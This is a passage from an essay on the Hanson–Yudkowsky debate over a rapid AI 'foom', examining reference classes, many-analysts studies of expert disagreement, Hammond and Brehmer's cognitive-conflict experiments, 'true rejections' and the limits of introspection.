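Hanson also tried to test Yudkowsky's abstractions against all of history. If changes to the optimisation process matter most, he reasoned, growth should have jumped most when natural selection and human culture began, and less when cells, sex, writing and science appeared. The record does not fit this pattern, because the jumps that came with humans, farming and industry were of similar size. Writing did appear at roughly the same time as farming, but it is hard to believe that writing caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did not help much with crops.

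Yudkowsky had not expected anyone to derive such predictions from his view, and he had not thought of farming when he considered major innovations. He wanted to measure how fast a process finds better designs, and he argued that progress in design need not show up as higher output. A new kind of wolf might use 10% more energy a day and be 20% better at hunting. It would replace the old kind, but with a limited supply of rabbits the land would then support fewer wolves, so someone who measured progress by counting wolves would see a decline.

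The wolves are a fair example, but they make Yudkowsky's view harder to test. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change of this kind to speed up growth if past ones had not. He hoped Yudkowsky could connect his abstractions to some other data if he could not connect them to the historical record. Yudkowsky answered that the evidence he needed depended on how much weight he put on the abstractions. He would need a close fit to the data to forecast a doubling time, but much less to doubt that AI would improve at a pace comfortable for humans. That is reasonable for a vague forecast about designs, but predicting a foom also means making a claim about output, since the AI has to become able to take over the world.

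### Test near, apply far

Hanson set out his general argument on 3 December, in a short post called "Test Near, Apply Far". It runs roughly as follows:

1. Inventing a new abstraction is easy, and there are countless ways of dividing up the world.
2. That one can describe events in certain terms is therefore no reason to trust those terms.
3. An abstraction earns trust by giving useful insights that other abstractions do not easily give.
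4. It is easiest to check this "near", where people know a lot and can compare many cases.
5. The creation of machine minds is "far", because people know little about it.
6. So one should approach it with abstractions that have already worked well near.

A company with doubts about prediction markets, for example, should test them on a topic where many similar forecasts come due within a short time, rather than on the distant future. Likewise, an astronomer who explains the great voids in space by a new kind of matter should first look for that matter closer to Earth.

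Hanson called abstractions "vetted" if a research community had long tested them on real cases. He thought growth economics had the best supply of them for this subject, because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky had largely developed his own abstractions, and few others had adopted them.

The first five steps are hard to dispute. The last step also requires the far case to work enough like the near ones. Astronomers can usually assume that distant matter obeys the same physics as matter on Earth, but Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an economy would obey the same economics once somebody could redesign the minds in it.

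Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would have handled the arrival of human intelligence using only abstractions testable beforehand. Hanson found it hard to say what evidence an observer would have had, and conceded that some observers might not have had enough to do a decent job. His rule could therefore have failed at one of the transitions on which he based his forecast. But he didn't claim that the rule always works, and Yudkowsky had no method that would clearly have done better.

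### Whether the economists' abstractions were safer

Yudkowsky's main reply was that the past "underconstrains" abstractions, meaning that several fit the same data. The calendar and thinking-time versions of Moore's law were one example. He added a third version, in which investment in factories and research grew faster than computing power, so that each extra dollar bought less.

Yudkowsky also found an example in economics. According to one theory of growth, people create new ideas by combining old ones, say three at a time. A hundred ideas can form 161,700 such combinations, and a thousand can form about 166 million. Nobody can explore them all, so progress depends on how many explorers there are. He pointed out that the theory's predictions use only the claim that there are more ideas to explore than people to explore them, so any other theory that includes this claim would fit the data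 just as well. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether ideas come from combining others in threes, and how ideas arise is what would interest someone trying to forecast an AI that has them.

Extrapolating a trend can mislead even when the trend continues. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and extrapolated Moore's law to predict when machines would match it. Yudkowsky noted that by 2008 supercomputers had exceeded Moravec's forecast, but the AI Moravec had expected by then had not arrived.

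Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky thought growth economics was useless, or just no better than his own ideas. Yudkowsky said he had nothing against the theory he had singled out, and only wanted people to know which parts of a theory the data supported. He did not think any simple rule would establish one's favourite abstractions as the best.

Yudkowsky also objected that economists had tested their abstractions only on human beings. Hanson found this odd, because people usually complain that economic models contain too little humanity. Economists often assume that everyone is identical, selfish, fully informed and free of mental mistakes. He wrote that, to a first approximation, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs. This answers only part of the objection, because although the agents may be abstract, the numbers in a growth model, such as how strongly output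 responds to labour, come from economies in which humans did the thinking.

Yudkowsky finally demanded that Hanson apply his standard evenly, since Hanson's own model of machine labour described a world no economist had observed. He asked Hanson to state "aloud for all to hear" his criterion for how many new assumptions one could add to an old equation before it stopped counting as vetted. Yudkowsky thought his own chip model added fewer than Hanson's paper did.

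Hanson replied that he had used one of the simplest standard models, and that the specialists who had spent decades vetting such models were best placed to judge. The two discussed asking an economist, but the colleague Hanson suggested had already read his paper and liked it. Hanson never gave a general criterion, and it's hard to see what one would look like, since vetting comes in degrees and every forecast about AI adds something untested.

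Yudkowsky granted that unvetted abstractions often fail. But his whole argument concerned what happens when someone redesigns a mind, and if Hanson rejected every claim about that as unvetted, Yudkowsky had little left to say.

### Reference class tennis

In June 2012 Yudkowsky named this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Each player has a favourite comparison and answers the other's by repeating it. Hanson compared AI to the farming and industrial revolutions, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil compared it to things that improve at the pace of Moore's law. Yudkowsky preferred the approach he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took in their conversations, which was to suppose that somebody took a particular step and try to work out what would happen.

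Hanson answered in February 2013, in a post reprinted in his and Yudkowsky's book. He denied ever claiming to have the one true analogy. The arrival of humans, farming and industry gave him only a weak prior. These cases suggested to him that sudden, lasting jumps in growth are very rare, that the gains have spread more evenly each time, and that better ways of sharing innovations were the main cause. He granted that AIs able to redesign minds would be something new. But he argued that dozens of factors had come and gone over the last few million years and growth had jumped only three times, so one more factor would probably not cause another jump unless the study of growth gave some reason to think it was special.

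This argument also relies on a reference class, the factors that affect growth, and the size of that class depends on how one divides them up. If "dozens" means 60, three jumps give each factor a 5% chance of causing one. If the same factors are merged into 30, the chance is 10%. Both figures cover only the chance of a jump in growth, not whether a single project would keep the gains.

Hanson recognised that judgment was involved. Yudkowsky compared a foom to the origin of natural selection and the arrival of humans because he thought all three involved a change in the basic structure of the world's best optimisation process. Hanson said that this depended on what one counts as "basic", and that the best way to train one's intuitions about that was to study the literature on economic growth. He now allowed that a new problem may need some new concepts, but objected to relying mainly on those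 and largely ignoring the old ones. This was more moderate than his advice in 2008, when he called the far "just the wrong place to try new things".

### Three philosophical accounts

Philosophers have long known that a case belongs to many reference classes. To estimate the chance that an aircraft will crash, one could use the crash rate of all aircraft, of that model, or of that airline over the past ten years. These rates differ, and nothing about the aircraft determines which one is right. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that some form of this "reference class problem" affects every account of probability informative enough to guide expectations, not just those that define probability as a frequency.

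AI forecasters still face the choice between two clocks, even when they use an outside view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one such method, which Tom Davidson published in 2021. It treats AI research as a series of trials, each with some chance of success, and estimates that chance from the record of other technologies. The central estimates for human-level AI run from the middle of the century to as early as the 2030s, depending largely on what one counts as a trial and how fast one thinks the inputs to research are growing. Trials arrive at a steady pace if each is a calendar year, but they can arrive much faster if each is a certain amount of computation.

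Hájek's problem explains why Hanson could not simply take his prior from the historical record. But it does not explain why he and Yudkowsky preferred different reference classes. Yudkowsky mostly wanted to do without reference classes.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in a 1977 essay that scientists judge theories by shared values, including accuracy, consistency, breadth, simplicity and fruitfulness. Two scientists can accept all of these values and still choose different theories, because they weigh or apply them differently. One of his examples was the eighteenth-century dispute over combustion. The oxygen theory explained the weights of substances before and after a reaction, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, and chemists had to decide which success mattered more.

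In 1985, Robert Fogelin described a more drastic kind of disagreement. He held that an argument can settle a dispute only if the parties share enough background beliefs and ways of resolving disagreements. Without these, they have a "deep disagreement", which no argument can resolve even if both sides are unbiased, consistent and careful. He thought some disputes over abortion were like this.

Fogelin's account fits the foom debate worst. Hanson and Yudkowsky shared a theory of probability, most of the relevant history and the belief that they ought to agree. Each also conceded the other's good points. They came closest to a deep disagreement when Yudkowsky asked what standard Hanson was judging him by and got no general answer, but even then Yudkowsky thought a suitable referee could help.

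Kuhn's account fits best. Both men wanted abstractions that match the past, apply widely and reveal causes. Hanson gave most weight to a long record of use by many people, and Yudkowsky to a causal account that would still hold after the causes themselves had changed. Kuhn's account falls short because scientists with different weightings usually converge as one theory accumulates successes that nobody can ignore, whereas the foom debate was about an event that might happen once, and both men wanted to know the answer beforehand. Different weightings also can't explain the whole dispute, because the two disagreed about matters of fact, such as how much of intelligence comes from a few big insights.

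### The same obstacle in 2021

In 2021 Yudkowsky held a series of discussions with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and the use of abstractions was again in dispute. Ngo's summary, *3rd discussion*, which Yudkowsky had not checked, begins by comparing the disagreement to the debate with Hanson. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had put too much faith in recursive self-improvement in that debate, and was now doing the same with "consequentialism", the idea that a capable mind chooses its actions for their results. Ngo considered both to be powerful abstractions that become much messier in the real world. He thought the success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had already made recursion less relevant than Yudkowsky had expected.

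Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed AI would reach human-level generality through recursion. His posts from 2008 only partly support him. On 3 December of that year he allowed that programmers might push an AI that could not improve itself up to average human ability, but he called this unlikely and wrote that it would count "as a hit against me to some degree". Deep learning up to 2021 had looked much more like this scenario than like a program rewriting itself, so by his own standard it counted modestly against him.

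Ngo then asked for what Hanson had wanted in 2008, a readily available test of the theory. If expected utility theory (the standard theory of rational choice) was as deep as Yudkowsky believed, what new predictions had come from it? Yudkowsky answered that people had already made most of its predictions on shallower grounds. The theory predicts, for example, that people want some things more than others and act to get them. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which he thought explained a lot about human minds even though it is hard to get new predictions from it.

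Ngo was not satisfied. He said that people easily overrate a theory that fits known data elegantly, and that making predictions in advance is about the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that there were only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, and that everyone had already seen how both turned out. He said people could either reason about these examples as carefully as possible, or claim to be too modest to do so and rely on some other theory without admitting it.

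Afterwards Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky's basic intuitions about intelligence did not seem too implausible to him, but that they could not support all the conclusions Yudkowsky drew from them. He thought that, as in the foom debate, the two sides had different attitudes to high-level abstractions, which had limited what they could achieve by discussing AI itself. He found even the attitudes hard to define. He did not recommend more debate, because he expected it to run into the same obstacle. He suggested instead that someone should try to understand Yudkowsky's view well enough to derive its conclusions afresh, and then explain them in a way that gave people something more concrete to disagree about.

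## Experiments in which experts judge the same data

Hanson and Yudkowsky each chose the parts of history he thought relevant. Other researchers have given many experts the same data and question, and let them choose only how to answer it. If the experts' answers still differ, a lack of facts can't explain the disagreement.

### Three projects

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. The data covered 2,053 players in the top men's leagues of four European countries and included the number of red cards each player had received from each referee he had met in his career. Two people who did not know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs.

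The organisers compared the answers as odds ratios, meaning the odds of a red card for players with the darkest skin divided by the odds for those with the lightest. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The teams' estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. The teams used different statistical methods and adjusted for different facts about the players. Twenty adjusted for a player's position and 11 for his height, while three adjusted only for the number of games. The teams used 21 different combinations of adjustments.

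In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues had 73 teams test a well-known hypothesis from social science, that immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams had surveys from 31 countries, some going back to 1985, and yearly figures on immigration. They submitted 1,253 statistical models with numerical results, no two of them identical. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of them, supported it in 23, and said in 12 that the data could not test it.

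In ecology, Gould, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 170 teams for *Same data, different analysts*. Some teams studied whether young blue tits grow less when they have more siblings in the nest, using data from an experiment in which researchers had moved chicks between nests. Others studied how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings on 351 plots in Australia.

The table shows how many estimates were statistically significant, meaning far enough from "no effect" that chance alone would rarely produce them.

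| Question | Estimates | Significant in one direction | Not significant | Significant in the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cards | 29 | 20 (more for dark skin) | 9 | 0 |
| Immigration | 1,253 | 25% (less support) | 58% | 17% |
| Blue tits | 131 | 93 (less growth) | 36 | 2 |
| Eucalyptus | 79 | 15 (fewer seedlings) | 53 | 11 |

The experts disagreed much more on some questions than on others. Of the 74 teams that drew a conclusion about blue tits, 64 thought that more siblings meant less growth, and none thought the opposite. On eucalyptus, 31 of 63 teams found no relationship, 18 a negative one, 6 a positive one and 8 a mixture. Nobody knew the right answer to any of these questions, so we can't tell from the spread of answers which teams were wrong.

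### Beliefs, expertise and method

The red-card teams' prior beliefs do not clearly explain their results. Before the teams saw the data, their leaders rated how likely they thought it was that referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The correlation between these ratings and the teams' later estimates was only 0.14. By the time the teams submitted their final reports, it was 0.43, apparently because the leaders had revised their beliefs to fit their results. With 29 teams, however, the true value of the first correlation could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.49, so prior beliefs could have had a moderate influence that the study did not detect.

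Expertise explained little of the disagreement either. The nine red-card teams with the strongest statistical credentials had a median estimate of 1.39, compared with 1.30 for the other teams, and their results varied about as much.

Breznau and colleagues also found no significant effect of expertise or prior belief. They recorded in detail what each team had done and tested whether any of 107 features, each shared by at least three teams, predicted the results. Choices of research design explained 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results, and the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%. After all adjustments, 95.2% remained unexplained. Breznau and colleagues attributed this unexplained variation to countless small choices that differ between researchers, many of which people do not notice making.

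The 95.2% of variation left unexplained could still have identifiable causes. For comparison, Breznau and colleagues simulated 2,304 models by combining 23 choices in different ways. All the variation among these models must come from those choices, yet the same kind of analysis attributed only about 16% of it to them. Presumably the effect of one choice depends on the others, and the analysis largely missed such combinations. A disagreement like Hanson and Yudkowsky's may be just as hard to explain by listing their assumptions one at a time.

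Breznau later changed his mind about prior beliefs. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, argued that the first analysis hid any effect of politics that worked through modelling choices, because it compared teams while holding those choices fixed. Without adjustment, teams that favoured immigration produced estimates averaging only 0.033 higher than those of teams that opposed it. After they adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines and some other characteristics, the gap was 0.085, and five modelling choices accounted for about two-thirds of that gap.

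*Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, by Auspurg and Brüderl, argues that this result depended on a coding error that in effect excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted it. A blog post, *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, quotes their finding that the effect was indistinguishable from zero in 81 other reasonable versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau replied in *A lack of robustness in robustness checking* that there was no coding error and nothing to correct. Although both pairs have the same data, they still disagree about why the original teams reached different results.

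In these studies, honest analysts with nothing to gain also reached very different conclusions, so it would be rash to assume that either Hanson or Yudkowsky reached his view of takeoff because he wanted it to be true. But the studies are too small and too disputed to rule out that people's existing beliefs have some influence on their conclusions.

### Vague questions and weak analyses

Some critics think the teams were answering different questions. In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) pointed out that the immigration project had at least two measures of immigration and six of support for social policy, including policies as different as pensions and unemployment. If immigration reduces support for one policy but not another, two teams could give opposite answers and both be right. In *Reply to Engzell*, Breznau and Rinke (2023) answered that social scientists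 often start with a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, and that their design copied this situation. This is a good defence of the project's realism, but it doesn't establish how much of the spread in results was disagreement about a single claim. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (2024), a comparison of such projects, omitted this one because it was unclear which of a team's several results to use.

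The red-card question was ambiguous too. According to *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* (2025), sociologists who reanalysed the project found four different interpretations of the question and attributed the spread in results to them. The question could mean whether dark-skinned players get more red cards overall, or whether they get more than light-skinned players in the same position. A team had to choose an interpretation before it could decide whether to adjust for position.

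The spread also looks smaller when one compares the sizes of the estimates instead of counting how many were significant. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023), in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, noted that 90% of the immigration estimates were within 0.037 of zero. In those estimates, a one-standard-deviation rise in immigration changed support by less than 4% of a standard deviation. The teams mostly agreed that the effect was tiny but disagreed about whether it existed. The red-card estimates were also closer together than their range suggests. Twenty-two of the 29 lay between 1.10 and 1.48, and the team with the highest estimate, 2.93, gave an uncertainty range of 0.11 to 78.66.

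Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in the opposite way. Taken at face value, their figures of 1% and 10% imply that both would have answered "probably not" to a yes-or-no question about foom, which would have hidden the tenfold difference between their estimates.

Other critics blame poor analysis. The ecology project gives them some support, but only on its eucalyptus question. Most of the eucalyptus estimates were within 0.2 of zero, on a scale similar to a correlation, but one was −4.47. The most extreme results came from analyses that used a small part of the data or averaged away most of the detail. When Gould and colleagues removed the two highest and two lowest estimates, the variance beyond what sampling error would produce fell from 0.27 to 0.01. For blue tits, the same step reduced it only from 0.08 to 0.07. Removing every analysis that a reviewer had called unpublishable did not change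 the blue tit figure.

It is also hard to tell which analyses are weak. In the ecology project, 153 reviewers judged the methods without seeing the results, and their ratings of the same analysis agreed barely more than they would by chance. In the red-card project, the results of highly rated analyses varied about as much as the others, although *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* mentions a reanalysis in which results were more alike where other analysts had more confidence in the method. If specialists can't agree on which analyses of a dataset are good, an onlooker in 2008 had little chance of telling whether Hanson or Yudkowsky had made better use of history.

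The organisers of these projects may have picked questions on which analysts were especially likely to differ. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) therefore used a random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five people reanalyse one claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Only 34% of the effect sizes were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. For 34 of the 100 claims, every reanalyst agreed with the original conclusion. Reanalysts who rated themselves as more expert did not agree with the original conclusion more often.

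These figures may be somewhat too favourable, because the reanalysts had seen the original papers and the sample left out studies whose published results nobody could reproduce. Still, experts who analyse the same ordinary dataset seem rarely to contradict each other flatly. Reanalysts confirmed the conclusions of experiments 13 percentage points more often than those of observational studies. The foom debate had no experiments and only a handful of past transitions to draw on, so one would expect opinions about it to vary more.

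Analysts also signed up for these projects without knowing whether they would disagree with anyone, whereas Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for a month because they already knew they disagreed. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence of how far apart informed people in general were in 2008.

### When the experts talk

The teams in most of these projects worked separately, whereas Hanson and Yudkowsky could answer each other. The red-card teams did eventually discuss their results by email. The standard deviation of their leaders' beliefs, on a five-point scale, fell from 1.20 when they submitted their final analyses to 0.70 after the discussion. Most analysts then agreed that darker-skinned players received more red cards and that the data could not show why.

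They also found one likely source of their disagreement. Ten teams had taken account of a player's league or club, and the leader of one team noticed that this might be why some of them had found no significant effect. The data listed only each player's current club, but the red cards went back over his whole career. The organisers asked the ten teams to rerun their models without these variables but let them choose which version to keep, and some kept the variables.

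In 1965, the psychologist Kenneth Hammond proposed a more controlled way to study such conversations. He thought two people with the same interests and values could be in conflict simply because they had learned to interpret the same information differently. In his experiments, Alice and Bob first learn separately to predict a number from several cues. Alice learns to rely mainly on one cue, and Bob on another. They then work together on new problems for which neither rule is quite right, without knowing that their training differed. For each problem, they state their own estimates, discuss them until they agree on a joint answer, and privately write down what they now think. If the problem has a correct answer, they then learn it.

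In 1976 Berndt Brehmer reviewed a decade of this research. The participants usually moved towards each other's rules, yet their estimates remained almost as far apart as before. They abandoned their old rules faster than they learned to use new ones, so they became inconsistent. A simplified equation shows how this keeps a disagreement going:

agreement = G × R<sub>1</sub> × R<sub>2</sub>

Agreement here is the correlation between the two people's estimates over many problems. G measures how similar their rules are, and R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub> measure how consistently each person applies their own rule. Suppose Alice and Bob start with fairly different rules (G = 0.6) that they apply very consistently (0.95 each). Their agreement is 0.54. After much discussion, their rules are nearly the same (G = 0.95), but their consistency has dropped to 0.75 each. Their agreement is now 0.53,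 so neither can tell from the other's answers that their rules have converged.

When the cues tend to rise and fall together, however, people who rely on different cues give similar estimates, so they agree more while changing their rules less. The similarity of two people's forecasts is therefore a poor guide to how similarly they think.

Inconsistency probably was not what kept the foom debate going. It affects people who are giving up their old rules, and Hanson and Yudkowsky hardly changed theirs. Participants had acquired their rules in a training session, while each of these two had spent years developing his. (Brehmer did report that many of the laboratory findings held for real tasks too.)

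The findings about feedback seem more relevant. Participants with a poor rule learned from partners with a good one when the cues predicted the answer well. When the cues predicted it badly, people applied their rules less consistently and agreed less. Participants who never learned the correct answers often compromised, which reduced their disagreement without making anyone visibly wrong. Hanson and Yudkowsky also had no correct answers to learn from, but they did not compromise.

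Hammond and Brehmer also developed a computer program, POLICY, that let people compare the weights they gave to each cue and see what would happen if they changed them. This kind of feedback helped people resolve their differences faster. Working out someone's weights from their judgments requires many similar cases. Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about a single future event, so each had to rely largely on the other's account of his reasons.

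## Stated reasons and decisive reasons

Such an account can be wrong even when it is sincere. On 6 December 2008 Yudkowsky published "Is That Your True Rejection?", a post about people who reject an idea for one reason and then give another. He had in mind those who hear his views on superintelligence and ask why they should believe someone without a PhD.

Yudkowsky thought that most of them had dismissed the idea before they considered his education, because it sounded like science fiction or the teachings of a doomsday cult. He thought that when somebody asked them why, they looked for a justification and found his missing degree. Yudkowsky called a person's real reason the true rejection. Hanson and Yudkowsky's book defines it as "whichever causes were decisive as a matter of historical fact" when the person first rejected the idea.

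In this example, the missing PhD is only the stated reason. The best reason would be the strongest objection anyone could make, perhaps that no program in 2008 had kept improving itself for long. The person may never have thought of that objection. A hidden premise is an unstated assumption that an argument depends on. "He has no PhD, so I needn't believe him" works only if people without PhDs are rarely right about such things. A critic can find that premise by examining the argument, but can't find the science fiction that way because it isn't part of the argument.

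Yudkowsky had two reasons to suspect that his lack of a PhD was an excuse. Nobody complained about it when he wrote about human rationality. He also expected that if he got a PhD, the people who had objected to his lack of one would tell him to come back when he had tenure at a major university. He thought they would not believe even a Harvard professor who said such strange things, so he guessed that credentials alone begin to overcome a stranger's first impression at about the level of a Nobel Prize.

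Yudkowsky's other example was Eric Drexler, who made nanotechnology famous. Critics asked Drexler for technical details or told him to come back with a PhD. He spent six years working out the details, earned a doctorate under the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and published the book *Nanosystems*. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, none of those critics changed their minds. Yudkowsky's own institute started a software project and appointed a professor as director of research, as its critics seemed to want, but little changed. Its credibility rose only when famous people joined or funded it.

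But the critics may have meant what they said. A commenter on Yudkowsky's LessWrong version of the post thought chemists had ignored *Nanosystems* because it did not address questions a chemist would ask, such as how to synthesise the molecules. If so, Drexler supplied the wrong details. Another commenter pointed out that if doing a PhD tends to make people give up strange ideas, an idea that survives one deserves more credit.

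Suppose 90% of believers in a false idea of this kind give it up during doctoral study, but only 30% of believers in a true one do. Believers are then seven times as likely to keep a true idea (70%) as a false one (10%), a likelihood ratio of 7. A critic who gave the idea a 1% chance of being true should raise that to about 7% when a believer finishes the PhD and still holds it. The critic asked for the PhD sincerely and gave it proper weight, but still thinks the idea is very likely wrong, so to Yudkowsky the critic would seem not to have moved.

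### Nine sources of lasting disagreement

Yudkowsky suspected that when two rational people try to resolve a disagreement that has outlived its first exchange, they will usually find that its true sources are hard to communicate or hard to expose. He gave nine examples, which fall into three groups:

- **Knowledge:** well-supported science or mathematics that few people know, and long "inferential distances", where someone must explain many intermediate steps before a conclusion makes sense.
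- **Intuition and habit:** intuitions that are hard to put into words, the outlook of a profession (which may have good reasons for it), patterns that a person has learned to recognise from experience, and sheer habits of thought.
- **Motive:** an emotional commitment to a particular outcome, fear that someone will disprove a past mistake, and self-deception for the sake of pride or some other benefit.

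A disagreement can have a hidden source without either person being unreasonable. Many such sources are respectable, including the unspoken sense of what is plausible that Hanson gained from his years in computer research.

Yudkowsky argued that if both people could easily state their true rejections, they would probably have settled their disagreement at the first meeting. This is an argument from selection, and its strength depends on how many of the easy cases first meetings settle. Suppose that 80 of every 100 disagreements have sources that are easy to state and 20 have hidden ones. If first meetings settle 90% of the easy cases and 10% of the hidden ones, 8 easy and 18 hidden cases remain, so 69% of the remaining disagreements have hidden sources. If first meetings settle only half of the easy cases, 40 of those remain, and the hidden share falls to 31%.

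Hanson and Yudkowsky's first exchange, in June 2008, was hurried, so their continued disagreement after it means very little. Their disagreement after the exchanges that November and December is more telling, though even then they lacked time to answer some questions.

The inference also holds only if people who know each other's reasons will agree. In Acemoglu and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob could tell each other exactly how they interpret the test results and still disagree widely. The red-card project fits Yudkowsky's account better, because the problem with the club data was easy to understand but the teams discovered it only when they compared their work.

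### A belief with five weak reasons

Hanson replied under the post that there need not be just one "true objection", because many factors can together lead to an estimate. These could include whether Yudkowsky had a PhD, whether people with PhDs had reviewed his claims, and what they thought. In his printed reply, Yudkowsky discussed the terms on which he would write a thesis but did not address Hanson's general point.

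Suppose Alice's prior probability for a claim is 20%. She has five independent reasons to believe it, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Together they multiply her odds by 32, from 1:4 to 8:1. Bob then persuades her, one reason at a time, that all five are worthless.

| Reasons Bob has refuted | Alice's odds | Alice's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8:1 | 89% |
| One | 4:1 | 80% |
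| Two | 2:1 | 67% |
| Three | 1:1 | 50% |
| Four | 1:2 | 33% |
| All five | 1:4 | 20% |

When Bob asks Alice why she believes the claim, she gives one reason. He refutes it, but she still thinks the claim is very likely and gives another. The first reason was a real part of her case, and losing it lowered her confidence by nine percentage points, but Bob may conclude that it was an excuse, as Yudkowsky did about the PhD.

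Yudkowsky's definition still holds in this case, because he wrote of "causes" in the plural and the five reasons could be decisive together. But his test for detecting a false reason fails. If someone's verdict stays the same after a reason is refuted, that shows only that the reason wasn't necessary for the verdict. Whether a reason is necessary depends partly on where the person draws the line. If Alice will donate only when she is at least 85% sure of the claim, losing any one of the five reasons changes her decision.

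Bob can do better by asking Alice to list her reasons and say roughly how much each one matters before he argues with any of them. If she has five real reasons, her confidence should fall a little each time one fails. If she is making excuses, her confidence will stay the same, and she will probably come up with new reasons that weren't on the list.

The calculation also assumes that the reasons are independent. Alice might have five complaints about foom that all grew out of one early impression that it sounded like a cult. She would then have much less evidence than she thinks. Bob could refute all five complaints without addressing that impression, which would be her single true rejection.

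*Analyzing disagreements*, a set of notes on disputes about AI safety, reports the writer Gary Drescher's observation that people who discuss one piece of a worldview often get nowhere, because the listener lacks the other pieces that give it meaning. Yudkowsky, for example, takes the gap between chimpanzees and humans as support for foom, because a small change to the brain brought much more general intelligence, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano takes it as evidence against foom, because evolution had not been selecting for general intelligence.

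Hanson was right that an estimate need not have one decisive cause. In this debate, though, he thought locality mattered most, and the day after his comment he called it "the real sticking point".

### Examining one's own beliefs

On 8 December, in "True Sources of Disagreement", Yudkowsky wrote that each party has to take responsibility for examining its own beliefs, because it is very hard to see inside someone else's head. The day before, he had exhausted himself on a walk by asking why he held his view of how much AI depends on large insights, trying either to discover the cause of his belief or to doubt it enough to consider the question afresh. He did not see how Hanson could have done any of this for him, and presumed that he could not do it for Hanson either.

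The next day he listed three tests for his own predictions. First, he asked what he thought he knew and why he thought he knew it. Second, he asked how worried he felt about having to write an excuse if the prediction failed. Third, he imagined nature answering "So what?" to his clever analysis, and asked whether he would be as indignant as if Mars had begun to orbit the Sun in squares. The second and third tests measure how strongly he believes a prediction, which is useful to know, but only the first addresses why he believes it.

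When Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's abstractions were unvetted, Yudkowsky asked "in all humility" whether this was Hanson's true rejection. He suspected that Hanson disliked his premises or conclusions for other reasons, possibly good ones, and therefore demanded more proof from him. Hanson replied that he had already given more detailed reasons than the lack of vetting. He might well have said this if his estimate rested on several factors, but also if Yudkowsky was right.

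Yudkowsky thought it fair to ask an opponent whether a simple reason was the real one or came from a particular intuition or professional outlook. He wanted to leave the more embarrassing possibilities to the opponent's conscience. In his experience, people who psychoanalyse each other in public can quickly ruin a conversation.

He cited no study for this, but it is easy to see why it would happen. Suppose Hanson had accused Yudkowsky of believing in foom because it made Yudkowsky's work important. Yudkowsky would have denied it whether or not it was true, so Hanson would have learned almost nothing from the denial. Yudkowsky could also have accused Hanson of defending growth economics because he had spent years on it, and neither man could have checked the other's charge. Even if both charges were true, they would not settle whether a foom was coming. The two would have ended up defending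 their characters instead of discussing AI.

Neither man kept entirely to the rule. On 7 December Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky's scenario seemed "quite flattering to Einstein wannabes". The next day Yudkowsky suggested that Hanson's idea of Friendly AI as "a God to rule us all" was a likely source of "emotional fuel", and acknowledged that others could suspect him of the same thing. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky's book reprints, neither man responded to the other's remark.

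### Stockings, detergents and job applicants

Yudkowsky's rule assumes that people can discover by introspection why they believe things. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that they often cannot. On their account, someone explaining a judgment usually infers a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing the actual one.

In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Another 378 people judged four different nightgowns and again favoured those on the right.

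In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named things in various categories. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs, but hardly any gave them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or they liked the box.

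People also credited causes that had no detectable effect. In a third study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

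In the most informative experiment, Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows had women read a job applicant's file and rate her. The files varied in five respects, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how each fact had affected their ratings, while people who had not seen a file guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings.

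The women's reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects for ratings of intelligence, and the onlookers' guesses correlated 0.98. The women's reports correlated only −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 with the true effects for ratings of how likeable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant was, and the onlookers did about as badly. The women seem to have been right about intelligence because everyone knows that grades should count, not because they had observed how they made their own judgments.

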